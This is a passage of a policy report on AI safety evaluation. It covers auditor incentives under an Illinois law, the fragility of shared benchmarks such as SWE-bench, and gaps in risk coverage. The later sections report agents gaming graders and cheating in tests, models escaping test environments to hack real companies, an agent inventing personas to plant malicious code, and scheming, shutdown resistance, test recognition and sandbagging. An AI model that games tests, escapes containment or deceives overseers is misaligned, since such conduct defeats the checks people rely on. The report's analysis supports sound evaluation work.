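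The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days, and send the redacted version to the state. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million.

Finding auditors may be difficult. The bill passed the state senate 52 to 5 in May, but the newspaper group CNHI reported objections in committee about auditors' qualifications and the lack of audit standards. Didech, a lawmaker who supported the bill, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, according to the radio station Rewind 93.5. The law firm Latham & Watkins is less optimistic. It warns that accountants may not understand AI safety, and that AI safety researchers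 may never have done a formal audit or may not be independent enough. Lawmakers later clarified the qualifications and delayed the audit requirement by a year.

### Pooled fees and assigned auditors

The act stops a developer from paying more for a good report, but the developer still chooses its auditor every year. As an invented example, suppose an audit costs $2 million and a critical report cuts the auditor's chance of being rehired from 90% to 40%. The critical report would then cost the auditor an expected $1 million in income the next year.

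A regulator could remove this incentive by choosing the auditor itself and paying it from a pool that all the developers contribute to. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this idea in a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Where factories chose and paid their auditors, as was usual, the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their measurements repeated. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

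The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the pool. AI audits are also harder to check than chimney emissions readings, because a second auditor could reasonably disagree about whether a company "substantially" followed a vague framework. But the basic conflict of interest is the same, and there is no obvious reason AI auditors would be less tempted than pollution auditors.

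Illinois already requires large developers to pay a share of the cost of administering the act, and the legislature could extend that fee to cover the audits. If six developers each needed a $2 million audit every year, the state would have to raise $12 million annually, and it could base each developer's share on revenue so that the largest companies paid most. Because the fee would be compulsory, developers couldn't free ride as they can with a shared benchmark.

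Assigning auditors would be harder than collecting the money. A random draw requires several competent firms with no ties to the company, and many people who understand these models have worked for a developer or taken money from one. The state might assign a firm that knows little about a company's systems, and the company would have good reason to worry about giving a firm it didn't choose access to its trade secrets. Illinois could start by keeping a list of approved auditors, limiting how many years in a row a developer can use the same one, and paying a second firm to repeat a sample of the checks.

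Open Philanthropy's 2025 call also sought technical ways to protect developers' secrets. Researchers are working on methods that would let a developer prove that a particular model produced a particular test result without handing over the model. If these methods worked, a state could assign an auditor the developer didn't trust. The methods still need significant breakthroughs before anyone can use them on the largest models, so they are unlikely to be ready for the first Illinois audits in 2028.

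## What goes wrong when many evaluators rely on the same few tests

A shared test saves money only if many organisations use it, regardless of who pays for it. If the test has a flaw, it misleads all of them, and they have no separate result that might expose the problem. This is an evaluation monoculture, by analogy with a region that plants a single crop and can lose it all to one disease. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, by the maintainers of Inspect Evals, acknowledges that a central library could become a single point of failure and spread its errors across the field.

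A flaw can reach many evaluators at once in five ways. Shared software can contain a bug. A Hugging Face update that stopped some Inspect Evals tests from working was easy to notice, but a bug that shifts every score slightly is not. A shared dataset can contain questions whose correct answers are marked wrong. A shared grader can have a bias that affects every benchmark it is used to score. Developers can train on a shared test, deliberately or by accident, so that scores rise without any gain in ability. Several companies can hire the same contractor, whose mistake then affects all of their tests.

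### Why ten tests may be worth fewer than two

Evaluators often trust a result more when several tests agree, but the agreement means little if the tests share the same errors. Suppose each of k tests has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two tests have a correlation of r. The variance of the average of all k tests is then

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/k)

Averaging more tests reduces only the part of the error variance that the tests don't share. If the correlation r between the tests' errors is 0, averaging ten tests cuts the variance to a tenth of a single test's. If r is 0.6, it cuts the variance only to 0.64 of a single test's, so the ten tests carry about as much information as 1/0.64, or 1.6, independent tests. A thousand such tests would be equivalent to only about 1.7 independent tests.

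If a typical test misses a model's true score by 10 points, the average of ten tests with independent errors typically misses by about 3. If the tests' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average typically misses by 8. An evaluator who wrongly assumed independence would report a 95% margin of about ±6 points when the real one was ±16.

Here r is the correlation between errors, which is hard to measure because evaluators rarely know the true score. A high correlation between the scores themselves doesn't prove there is a monoculture, since two good tests of hacking ability should rank models similarly.

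Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured a closely related effect in 30,859 agent runs from 22 benchmarks, nine of them from Princeton's HAL leaderboard. They asked how reliably a benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they treated each pairing of a model with a scaffold as one product, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99. When they asked about the models alone, it was between 0.15 and 0.84, because some models do better in one scaffold than in another. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the reliability of a model ranking rises only to

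M / (M + S/n)

where M is the variance that comes from lasting differences between models, S is the variance that comes from models suiting some scaffolds better than others, and n is the number of scaffolds. If M and S are equal, a test with one scaffold can never exceed 0.5, however many tasks it has, while three scaffolds raise the limit to 0.75.

On these benchmarks, reliability would have risen by at most about 0.10, however many tasks were added. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. The exact numbers are uncertain because the HAL benchmarks have only two or three scaffolds each.

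### One model, several scores

The scaffold can have a large effect on a single score. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the coding tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own Claude Code. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, lists results for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench that differ by 20 points or more between scaffolds.

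Some of these gaps may be noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o passed between 40% and 67% of 15 customer service tasks, depending on the scaffold. But when the researchers reran a Claude model without changing anything, its score went from 73% to 87%, so chance could explain about half of GPT-4o's gap.

Prompt format can also affect how models rank. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared their model rankings with those from Stanford's HELM. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others, where a free-form answer had to match a label exactly. The lower figure is probably because HELM shows models worked examples and Desai and colleagues didn't. Both figures are rough, since only three models appeared in both sets.

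The most important example for safety involves the number of attempts a model gets. According to *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of whether a model can do AI research. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. A reader could reasonably be reassured by the first score and alarmed by the second.

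If every evaluator used the same scaffold, prompt and number of attempts, these disagreements would disappear, but the scores could still be wrong. An evaluator who saw only a score of 0.15 would have no reason to suspect that 0.72 was possible.

### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

The best-documented case of a flawed shared dataset is a test of coding ability. The test is relevant to safety because OpenAI tracks such abilities under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release.

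SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, which must pass tests the model can't see. OpenAI created the set in 2024 from 1,699 older problems, after three engineers had reviewed each one. Developers across the industry then reported their scores on it.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, such as using a function name that the description never mentions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

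About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If all of them were impossible to solve, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best model at the time scored 80.9%. Progress had slowed over the previous six months, which may have been because scores were nearing the highest the test allowed, not because models were reaching their limits.

OpenAI also found that models had seen the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix, or word-for-word details of the problem, for some tasks. These models come from three rival companies, but all were contaminated because developers train on public code. Leaked answers raise scores while faulty tests lower them, so it's hard to tell whether a score is too high or too low.

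OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test with 731 public tasks. Within eight months, the best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited that test too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and panels of five engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was faulty and withdrew its recommendation.

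A model that passes 80.3% of 731 tasks fails 144, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents judged broken. The agents judged that about 30 of the 200 had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. To pass the other 26 or more, the model must have guessed a requirement that the description omitted or misstated, or seen the answer before.

Other people had found similar problems. According to the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a programmer who audited the whole set concluded that 15–24% of it was unsolvable, and got no reply after raising this with the maintainers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

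Both benchmarks take their tasks from the history of real software projects, where engineers wrote tests to check one particular change. The replacement benchmark therefore had the same weakness as the original, and agreement between their results would have been poor evidence that either was right.

### Ten benchmarks that an agent could cheat

Benchmarks from unrelated teams can also share a design mistake. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, an automated auditor that reads a benchmark's code and looks for ways to score highly without doing the tasks. It found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a single task.

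On SWE-bench Verified, a nine-line file could make the testing software report that every test had passed. The two most common causes of such exploits were that the agent worked in the same environment as the grader, and that the grader relied on output the agent could alter. An evaluator who chose Terminal-Bench over SWE-bench Verified would therefore have been exposed to a similar exploit.

Wang, Li and colleagues then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but rerunning BenchJack turned up new ones on most benchmarks. Only four became much harder to cheat. After three rounds of repair, fewer than 10% of their tasks were still open to cheating, and two of the four had no such tasks left. The other benchmarks need a redesign that separates the agent from the grader.

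BenchJack looks for exploits on purpose, so its results don't show that published scores are false. But models sometimes cheat unprompted. The same paper cites METR's finding that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated in more than 30% of evaluation runs.

### Safety benchmarks that measure something else

A whole field can also rely on tests that don't measure what their names suggest. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) showed that many safety benchmarks rank models in much the same order as a general measure of capability. A developer could therefore raise its safety scores by training a more capable model and claim progress on safety.

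In 2026, Desai and colleagues studied 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Models' rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with their rankings on capability tests than with one another. Some of the correlations with capability were negative, as more capable models tended to do worse on the privacy and unsafe-behaviour tests.

BBQ, the test of social bias in HELM Safety, is an example. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the question doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, and it is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

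In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, which does not directly count correctly labelled safe records. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69, which is higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

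F1 scores on R-Judge, a safety benchmark, had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a general knowledge test. The share of safe records that models correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU, so whether R-Judge seemed to measure knowledge depended on the score used. The median correlation between the safety benchmarks was 0.22, which is low enough that one can't replace another. If evaluators all used the same one, they would miss what the others detect.

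*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), however, reports that safety training made agents less vulnerable by more than their general capability would predict, so safety and capability are only partly linked. Tests of dangerous abilities are also meant to track capability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which knows far more than GPT-2 but may be less safe because it could produce a weapon design that GPT-2 couldn't. The link with capability is therefore mainly a problem for tests that claim to measure good behaviour.

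Shared graders may add another distortion. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks marked by an AI grader resembled each other more than benchmarks on the same subject did. In a regression predicting how closely two benchmarks agreed, the coefficient was 0.53 for both using an AI grader and −0.06 for sharing a subject. This would be consistent with human labels having exposed errors that safety classifiers share. But the resemblance could also come from the answer format, since AI graders mark open-ended answers and models may behave differently when they aren't choosing from a list.

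### One contractor, four developers

*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (Semafor, August 2026) reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during hacking tests. All three companies had used the same contractor, Irregular. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had done the same in May, also in one of Irregular's tests.

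According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Irregular attributed the incidents to human error. The tests involved a fictional company whose name matched a real internet domain, and some of the test environments had internet access by mistake. Google said Gemini entered three companies' systems after mistaking them for part of the test, stopped when it identified them as real, and did no damage. Google didn't consider this misalignment. Meta said its own case involved no escape from a secure environment and no advanced attack, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

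Irregular called Google's case the "same issue" it had already reported, and said it had told all the affected companies in late July. But *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies made it public separately. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google had thought no public disclosure was needed. Someone who followed the news might have counted this one containment failure as four independent ones.

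Because all four companies used the same contractor, one correction also protected all of them. Irregular cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a better way to contain them. That is the right priority, but it may lead Irregular to underestimate, by a similar amount, what each company's models could do with the internet.

UK AISI's failure in July was similar in part, though it didn't involve Irregular. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer, who refused. The institute found no evidence of real harm.

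Unlike Irregular, UK AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters, and it describes both choices as common practice among evaluators. Practices like these can spread through a small field as easily as shared software. The institute now requires a specific reason for internet access, is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and is checking past tests for similar behaviour.

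The ten runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The 8% rate (10 of 122) isn't a reliable estimate of the rate elsewhere.

### The case for common tests, and the price of each remedy

Evaluators could avoid these problems by building everything separately, but then they couldn't compare their results, and most faults would probably go unnoticed. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified took at least 828 expert reviews, and its audit of SWE-bench Pro took about 1,430. At one hour and $100 per review (invented figures), the audits would cost about $83,000 and $143,000. Spending that much is worthwhile for a test that the whole industry uses, but much less so for one that a single team wrote for itself.

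Repairs to a shared tool also reach all its other users for free. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the center found several problems in the shared framework Harbor while running SWE-bench Pro, and contributed the fixes. It then checked its own set-up by reproducing the score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4.

It is better to keep common tests and spend part of the saving on checks. In the earlier invented example, ten organisations saved $3.4 million by sharing one test. The table shows the cost of five remedies, using the same figures ($300,000 to build a test, $100,000 to maintain it, $20,000 to adapt it and $40,000 to run it).

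| Remedy | What it can catch | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Build a second test from different sources, and have half the organisations use it | Faulty questions, and leaks of one test | $400,000 |
| Have one organisation repeat the first test in another framework | Software bugs, scaffold effects | $60,000 |
| Replace a quarter of the questions each year and keep the new ones hidden | Training on the test | $75,000 a year |
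| Rerun five older models after a repair that changes scores | False trends | $200,000 |
| Have people label 500 answers at $20 each | Grader bias | $10,000 |

All five would cost $745,000 in the first year and give back a little over a fifth of that saving.

The second test is the most expensive remedy, and its value depends on how much it differs from the first. By the formula above, two tests whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are worth 1.25 independent tests, while two with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 1.67. The same $400,000 therefore buys much more from a team that writes new tasks than from one that collects more tasks from the same public projects. Desai and colleagues suggest running a new benchmark on some of the models they tested and comparing the results with their published data, which would show whether the benchmark adds anything. Their study took about 1,050 hours on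 high-end chips, or roughly $3,000 at an assumed $3 an hour, so checking one benchmark should be cheap.

Like secret government tests, hidden questions are harder for outsiders to check for faults, and they make a test harder to share. The maintainers of Inspect Evals have trouble getting results on private test sets because each owner restricts access differently. They want one trusted procedure for everyone. NIST's planned platform could provide a similar procedure for the subjects it covers.

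Three AI graders whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 provide only as much information as 1.4 independent graders. A small sample of human labels is better value than more AI graders because people are less likely to make the same mistakes as the models.

The cost of adding a second contractor is harder to estimate. It would need its own secure environments and access to unreleased models, and few firms can do the work. Developers could at least agree to publish a contractor's failure together. This would cost almost nothing, and with such an agreement the public would have learned about Google's case seven weeks earlier.

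Evaluators with no extra money can still divide their budget among several tests. Hardy and colleagues project that dividing a fixed number of tasks among varied benchmarks could reach the same reliability at up to 83% lower cost, not counting the cost of setting up each benchmark. Once a free test exists, free riding becomes an even bigger obstacle, so a second test is less likely to appear without outside funding.

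## Safety risks that shared tests and public institutes leave uncovered

A second test helps with a risk that evaluators already measure, but some risks have no shared test, or only one that covers a small part of the problem.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) lists risks to check the tests against. Following the Code is voluntary, but regulators presume that developers who follow it comply with the matching parts of the AI Act. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Code sets a minimum of four risks to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that these four barely cover fundamental rights. But the Code also includes a wider set of risks for developers to consider, such as discrimination, damage to public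 mental health, collusion between AI systems and concentration of power.

Under the Code, a developer can treat a new model as similarly safe to an older one if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks. This makes missing tests matter more, because a model could gain an ability that the benchmarks don't measure and still meet this condition.

### What surveys of benchmarks have counted

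*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) found that the benchmarks developers commonly report hardly cover the most serious risks. The researchers read public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and chose five benchmarks these companies use plus a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each question by which of the Code's abilities and tendencies it tests. On a sample of 597 questions, its labels agreed well with those of human experts (kappa 0.75 for abilities and 0.82 for tendencies).

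Gemini linked 104,640 questions to a model's tendency to make things up and 56,249 to discrimination, but only 31 to hacking and 17 to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It linked none to evading human oversight, self-replication or automating AI research.

Those zeros cover only six popular tests. Four of the six mainly measure knowledge and reasoning, and Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests. By then UK AISI had published RepliBench, which measures the skills an agent would need to copy itself to other computers. The count also makes manipulation look well covered, because Prandi and colleagues included made-up facts and discrimination in that category. As a result, 88% of the questions count towards manipulation, but only 642 test persuasion or deception directly.

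Tests written for agents cover more of these risks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 such tests. Nine mainly test groups of agents and six test autonomy and resistance to human control. None mainly tests reliability, for example whether an agent behaves the same way when somebody rewords a request. Only five of the 40 use containerised or live environments, which are closer to real use than the simpler sandboxes in 34 others.

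Li and colleagues also ran 12 models through four of the benchmarks and found almost no agreement between the rankings. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.10. Some disagreement is expected because the four benchmarks cover three different risks, but a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the others.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviews 210 benchmarks and classes 170 as tests of known risks that the designers defined in advance. Another 33 are meant to find new forms of known risks, five test for problems that machine-learning researchers know well but safety tests usually ignore, and two could reveal harms nobody had predicted. Only 72 of the 210 include an explanation of which risks they leave out.

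Each of the Code's four main risks has an open test of some kind. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks by risk and used Inspect to run them on 18 models. Coverage was uneven. Of the 12,039 answers that two AI graders both scored, 6,605 concerned manipulation and 550 concerned loss of control.

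Emmerson and colleagues also reworded each question in several ways and placed it in an invented scenario, such as a request from a client. Counting only a model's worst answer to each question lowered the scores by 14 to 37 points. Some of that drop occurs because more versions give a model more chances to fail. For example, a model that passes each of five versions 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time if the results were independent. But real users can rephrase a request until it works, so the lower score may be closer to the real risk.

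### Which risks have a shared test

The table lists risks named in the Code alongside known tests for them. In the last column, "None known" is weaker evidence that no test exists, because a company or government can have a test without announcing it.

| Risk in the Code | Open test | Hidden or government-held test |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Benchmarks collected by Emmerson and colleagues | DualChem, from Scale AI and the US centre |
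| Cyber offence | Benchmarks collected by Emmerson and colleagues | Simulated attacks run by UK AISI; the classified US process described by the Federation of American Scientists |
| Loss of control | Six agent benchmarks listed by Li and colleagues | Tests for sabotage of safety research, run by UK AISI |
| Harmful manipulation | Benchmarks collected by Emmerson and colleagues | Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker |
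| Collusion or conflict between AI systems | Nine multi-agent benchmarks listed by Li and colleagues, all in sandboxes | None known |
| Discrimination | BBQ, which supplies 96% of the bias questions counted by Prandi and colleagues | Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker |
| Loss of privacy | Six agent benchmarks listed by Li and colleagues | AILuminate's official prompts, from MLCommons |
| Unreliable performance | For agents, seven partial tests and no dedicated one, according to Li and colleagues | None known |
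| Damage to public mental health | AILuminate's practice prompts on self-harm, from MLCommons; none known for dependence on a chatbot | AILuminate's official prompts on self-harm; none known for dependence |
| Concentration of power | None known, and not among the ten risks used by Li and colleagues | None known |

A filled cell means that somebody has written a test, but the test may not cover the most dangerous version of the risk.

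### Groups of agents and long tasks

The nine multi-agent benchmarks have exposed problems that single-agent tests would miss. In AgentLeak, agents passed private data to one another in their messages, and an evaluator who checked only the final output would have missed 42% of the violations. In another study, putting one agent in charge of the others raised the success rate of attacks from 62.5% to 83.7% on a set of coding tasks. But all nine benchmarks limit which tools the agents can use, and Li and colleagues found none that tests how one agent's mistake spreads through a group.

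Sharing a test does little to reduce the main expense of testing agents together, which is running the tests. Ten models need ten single-agent tests, but there are 55 possible pairs (counting a model with a copy of itself) and 220 groups of three. At $800 per agent per test, roughly the median bill for one agent on Princeton's leaderboard, the cost rises from $8,000 for single agents to $88,000 for pairs and $528,000 for groups of three. A developer has a reason to test its own models together, but much less reason to pay for tests with a competitor's. A joint exercise would suit these tests well, with several companies providing access to their models and everyone sharing the results.

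Long tasks create a separate problem because an agent can hold only a limited amount of text in its working memory. When that memory fills up, the agent's software typically replaces the older text with a summary. The summary may omit the user's first instruction, such as to ask before deleting anything, and the agent may then delete files without asking. Li and colleagues cite real incidents of this kind but found no benchmark that tests for it.

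Such a test looks feasible. An evaluator could give an agent a safety instruction, assign it enough work to trigger several summaries, and check whether it still follows the instruction. The runs would be long and expensive, so this gap seems to be due mostly to a lack of funding and attention.

### Loss of control and models that recognise a test

The six benchmarks on autonomy and control all date from 2025 or 2026, and only one had passed peer review by early 2026. Their results can depend heavily on the set-up. In one study, the rate of scheming (pursuing a hidden goal while deceiving the people in charge) fell from 59% to 3% when the experimenters removed a single tool. In another, Grok 4 resisted being shut down in 97% of trials. Both results show what a model can do under particular conditions, but an evaluator could not apply either rate to a real product.

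Models may also behave well in a test because they recognise it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, according to the website Live in the Future. As an invented example, suppose a model would take a harmful action in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would measure a rate of 0.2%. In 500 runs they would expect one harmful action instead of ten, and they would have a 37% chance of seeing none.

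Pooling results doesn't correct this error. If ten organisations each ran the test 500 times, their combined estimate would be more precise but still ten times too low. Publishing the test could make the error larger, because a model that has seen the scenario in training may recognise it more easily.

A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI has tried ten methods of detecting it in an auditing game, an exercise in which one team prepares models that may be hiding something and another team tries to find out whether they are. Experts still treat the wider problem of assessing loss-of-control risk as unsolved, and in July 2026 Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* listed it as a research priority.

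### Slow harm and studies with people

A lonely person could come to depend on a chatbot through months of flattering replies, each of which would pass a safety test. AILuminate excludes hazards that arise only through repeated interaction, as its makers acknowledge, but the Code's definition of harmful manipulation specifically mentions influence over several turns of conversation.

Manipulation is hard to test even in a single request, because the harm depends on the wording and the audience. When Emmerson and colleagues had a person check whether their rewritten requests still tested the original harm, 92% of the hacking requests passed, but only 67% of the manipulation requests did. The check covered just 24 requests for each risk, so the exact figures are uncertain.

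To measure dependence on a chatbot, researchers would have to follow users for months and compare them with similar people who didn't use it. They would also have to decide when heavy use becomes harmful, and there is no obvious rule for scoring that. Persuasion is easier to study because researchers can ask people for their opinions before and after a conversation. UK AISI has run large experiments on how AI models persuade people, and *Science* published the results in December 2025.

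Testing whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory also needs human participants. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio are sharing the cost of one such study, but it's difficult to repeat this for every new model. Suppose 10% of novices succeed with only the internet, and evaluators want to detect a rise to 20% with an AI model. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

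n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The constants allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The answer is 196 people per group, or 392 in total. At an invented cost of $5,000 per person, the study would cost about $2 million for one model.

Pooling could cut that bill. Ten separate studies would need 3,920 people and cost $19.6 million. If all ten models shared one internet-only group, the study would need 2,156 people and cost $10.8 million. The organisers would have to recruit everyone the same way and run all the groups at the same time. A badly run internet-only group would also distort all ten results.

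### Systems after release

Most shared tests examine one version of a model on one date, so they can miss problems that appear after release. The Code calls for each developer to monitor its own models until it withdraws them from the market. But developers hold most of the usage data, and a score can mislead outsiders who don't know what people ask the model.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* suggests multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of hateful requests and 84.8% of sexual ones. In WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, hateful requests make up 0.14% of the total and sexual ones 5.93%. By the formula, the model would answer about 7 hateful requests in every 100,000 and about 900 sexual ones. (The paper's own table gives 120 for sexual content, which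 doesn't follow from its formula.)

This method doesn't account for how serious each harm is, and a bank's customers won't ask the same questions as WildChat's users. Still, it shows why a benchmark alone can't give the rate of harm in use. UK AISI has analysed 177,000 AI agent tools to learn what tasks agents perform. That analysis helps evaluators choose realistic tests, but it doesn't show what went wrong when agents performed those tasks.

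### African languages

The governments' multilingual exercise covered ten languages, and only one of them, Kiswahili (Swahili), is African. A 2026 contest went much further. The GSMA, a trade body for mobile phone operators, sponsored it, and Zindi, an African data science platform, ran it. Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) records 42,329 attempts to make AI models misbehave, made by 320 participants competing for a $5,000 prize.

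GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* reports that the organisers removed near-duplicate attacks, then had several AI models score each remaining one on a 20-point scale that included whether it reflected local culture. To be kept, an attack also had to produce the harmful answer reliably. The final benchmark, published on 29 July 2026, has 4,216 tests. Swahili accounts for 33.4% of them, Hausa for 21.6%, Yoruba for 14.1%, Igbo for 9.3% and Zulu for 6.4%. Afrikaans, Amharic and Akan have between 3% and 4% each.

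The prize comes to about $1.20 per test, excluding staff, computing and the unpaid work of everyone who didn't win. This is a cheap way to build tests, but the smaller languages still have few of them. Amharic has about 139. If unsafe medical advice makes up the same share of those as of the whole benchmark (7.7%), only about 11 Amharic tests cover it, too few to estimate how often a model fails.

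The benchmark has no model scores yet, according to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*. The organisers kept only attacks that had worked, so the models that contestants attacked will tend to look worse on it than models they never tried. GSMA's description doesn't mention a check by native speakers after submission, which the governments' exercise had. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) presents another benchmark for African languages, built around safety policies, which could serve as a partial cross-check.

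### Three causes, and what more pooling could fix

Some tests are missing because nobody has paid for them. For example, nobody has funded a larger set of Amharic medical tests, although contestants have shown that people can write them and that models fail them. A company with a few Ethiopian customers may not find the work worthwhile on its own, but ten companies and a donor could easily afford it. Pooling money would help most with missing tests of this kind, including tests of lost safety instructions and of agents from competing companies.

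Other tests are missing because nobody knows how to measure the harm, as with dependence on a chatbot or deception by a model that recognises when it is being tested. More money would pay for research, but if a large consortium settled on one method too early, everyone could get the same wrong answer. Funders should instead pay several teams to try different methods and publish their data. A benchmark may not be able to measure the risk of concentrated power at all, because that risk depends on who controls AI systems as well as on what a model does.

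Other tests would be dangerous to publish, such as a list of prompts that reliably extract a recipe for a biological weapon. Evaluators can still share the cost of such a test if a trusted body keeps it secret and runs it for everyone, much as DualChem's owners keep its questions hidden. The technology for this probably still needs work, since the Singapore AISI report lists secure evaluation infrastructure as a research priority.

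The *Code of Practice for GPAI* could be a starting point, since it lets developers show that their results are reproducible by securely giving the EU's AI Office their test data, code and methods. If several did so, the office could compare tests that competitors would not show one another, and tell all of them about a common weakness. It would first need rules on whether it may run one company's test on another's model. Without such rules, developers would have good reason to hand over as little as possible.
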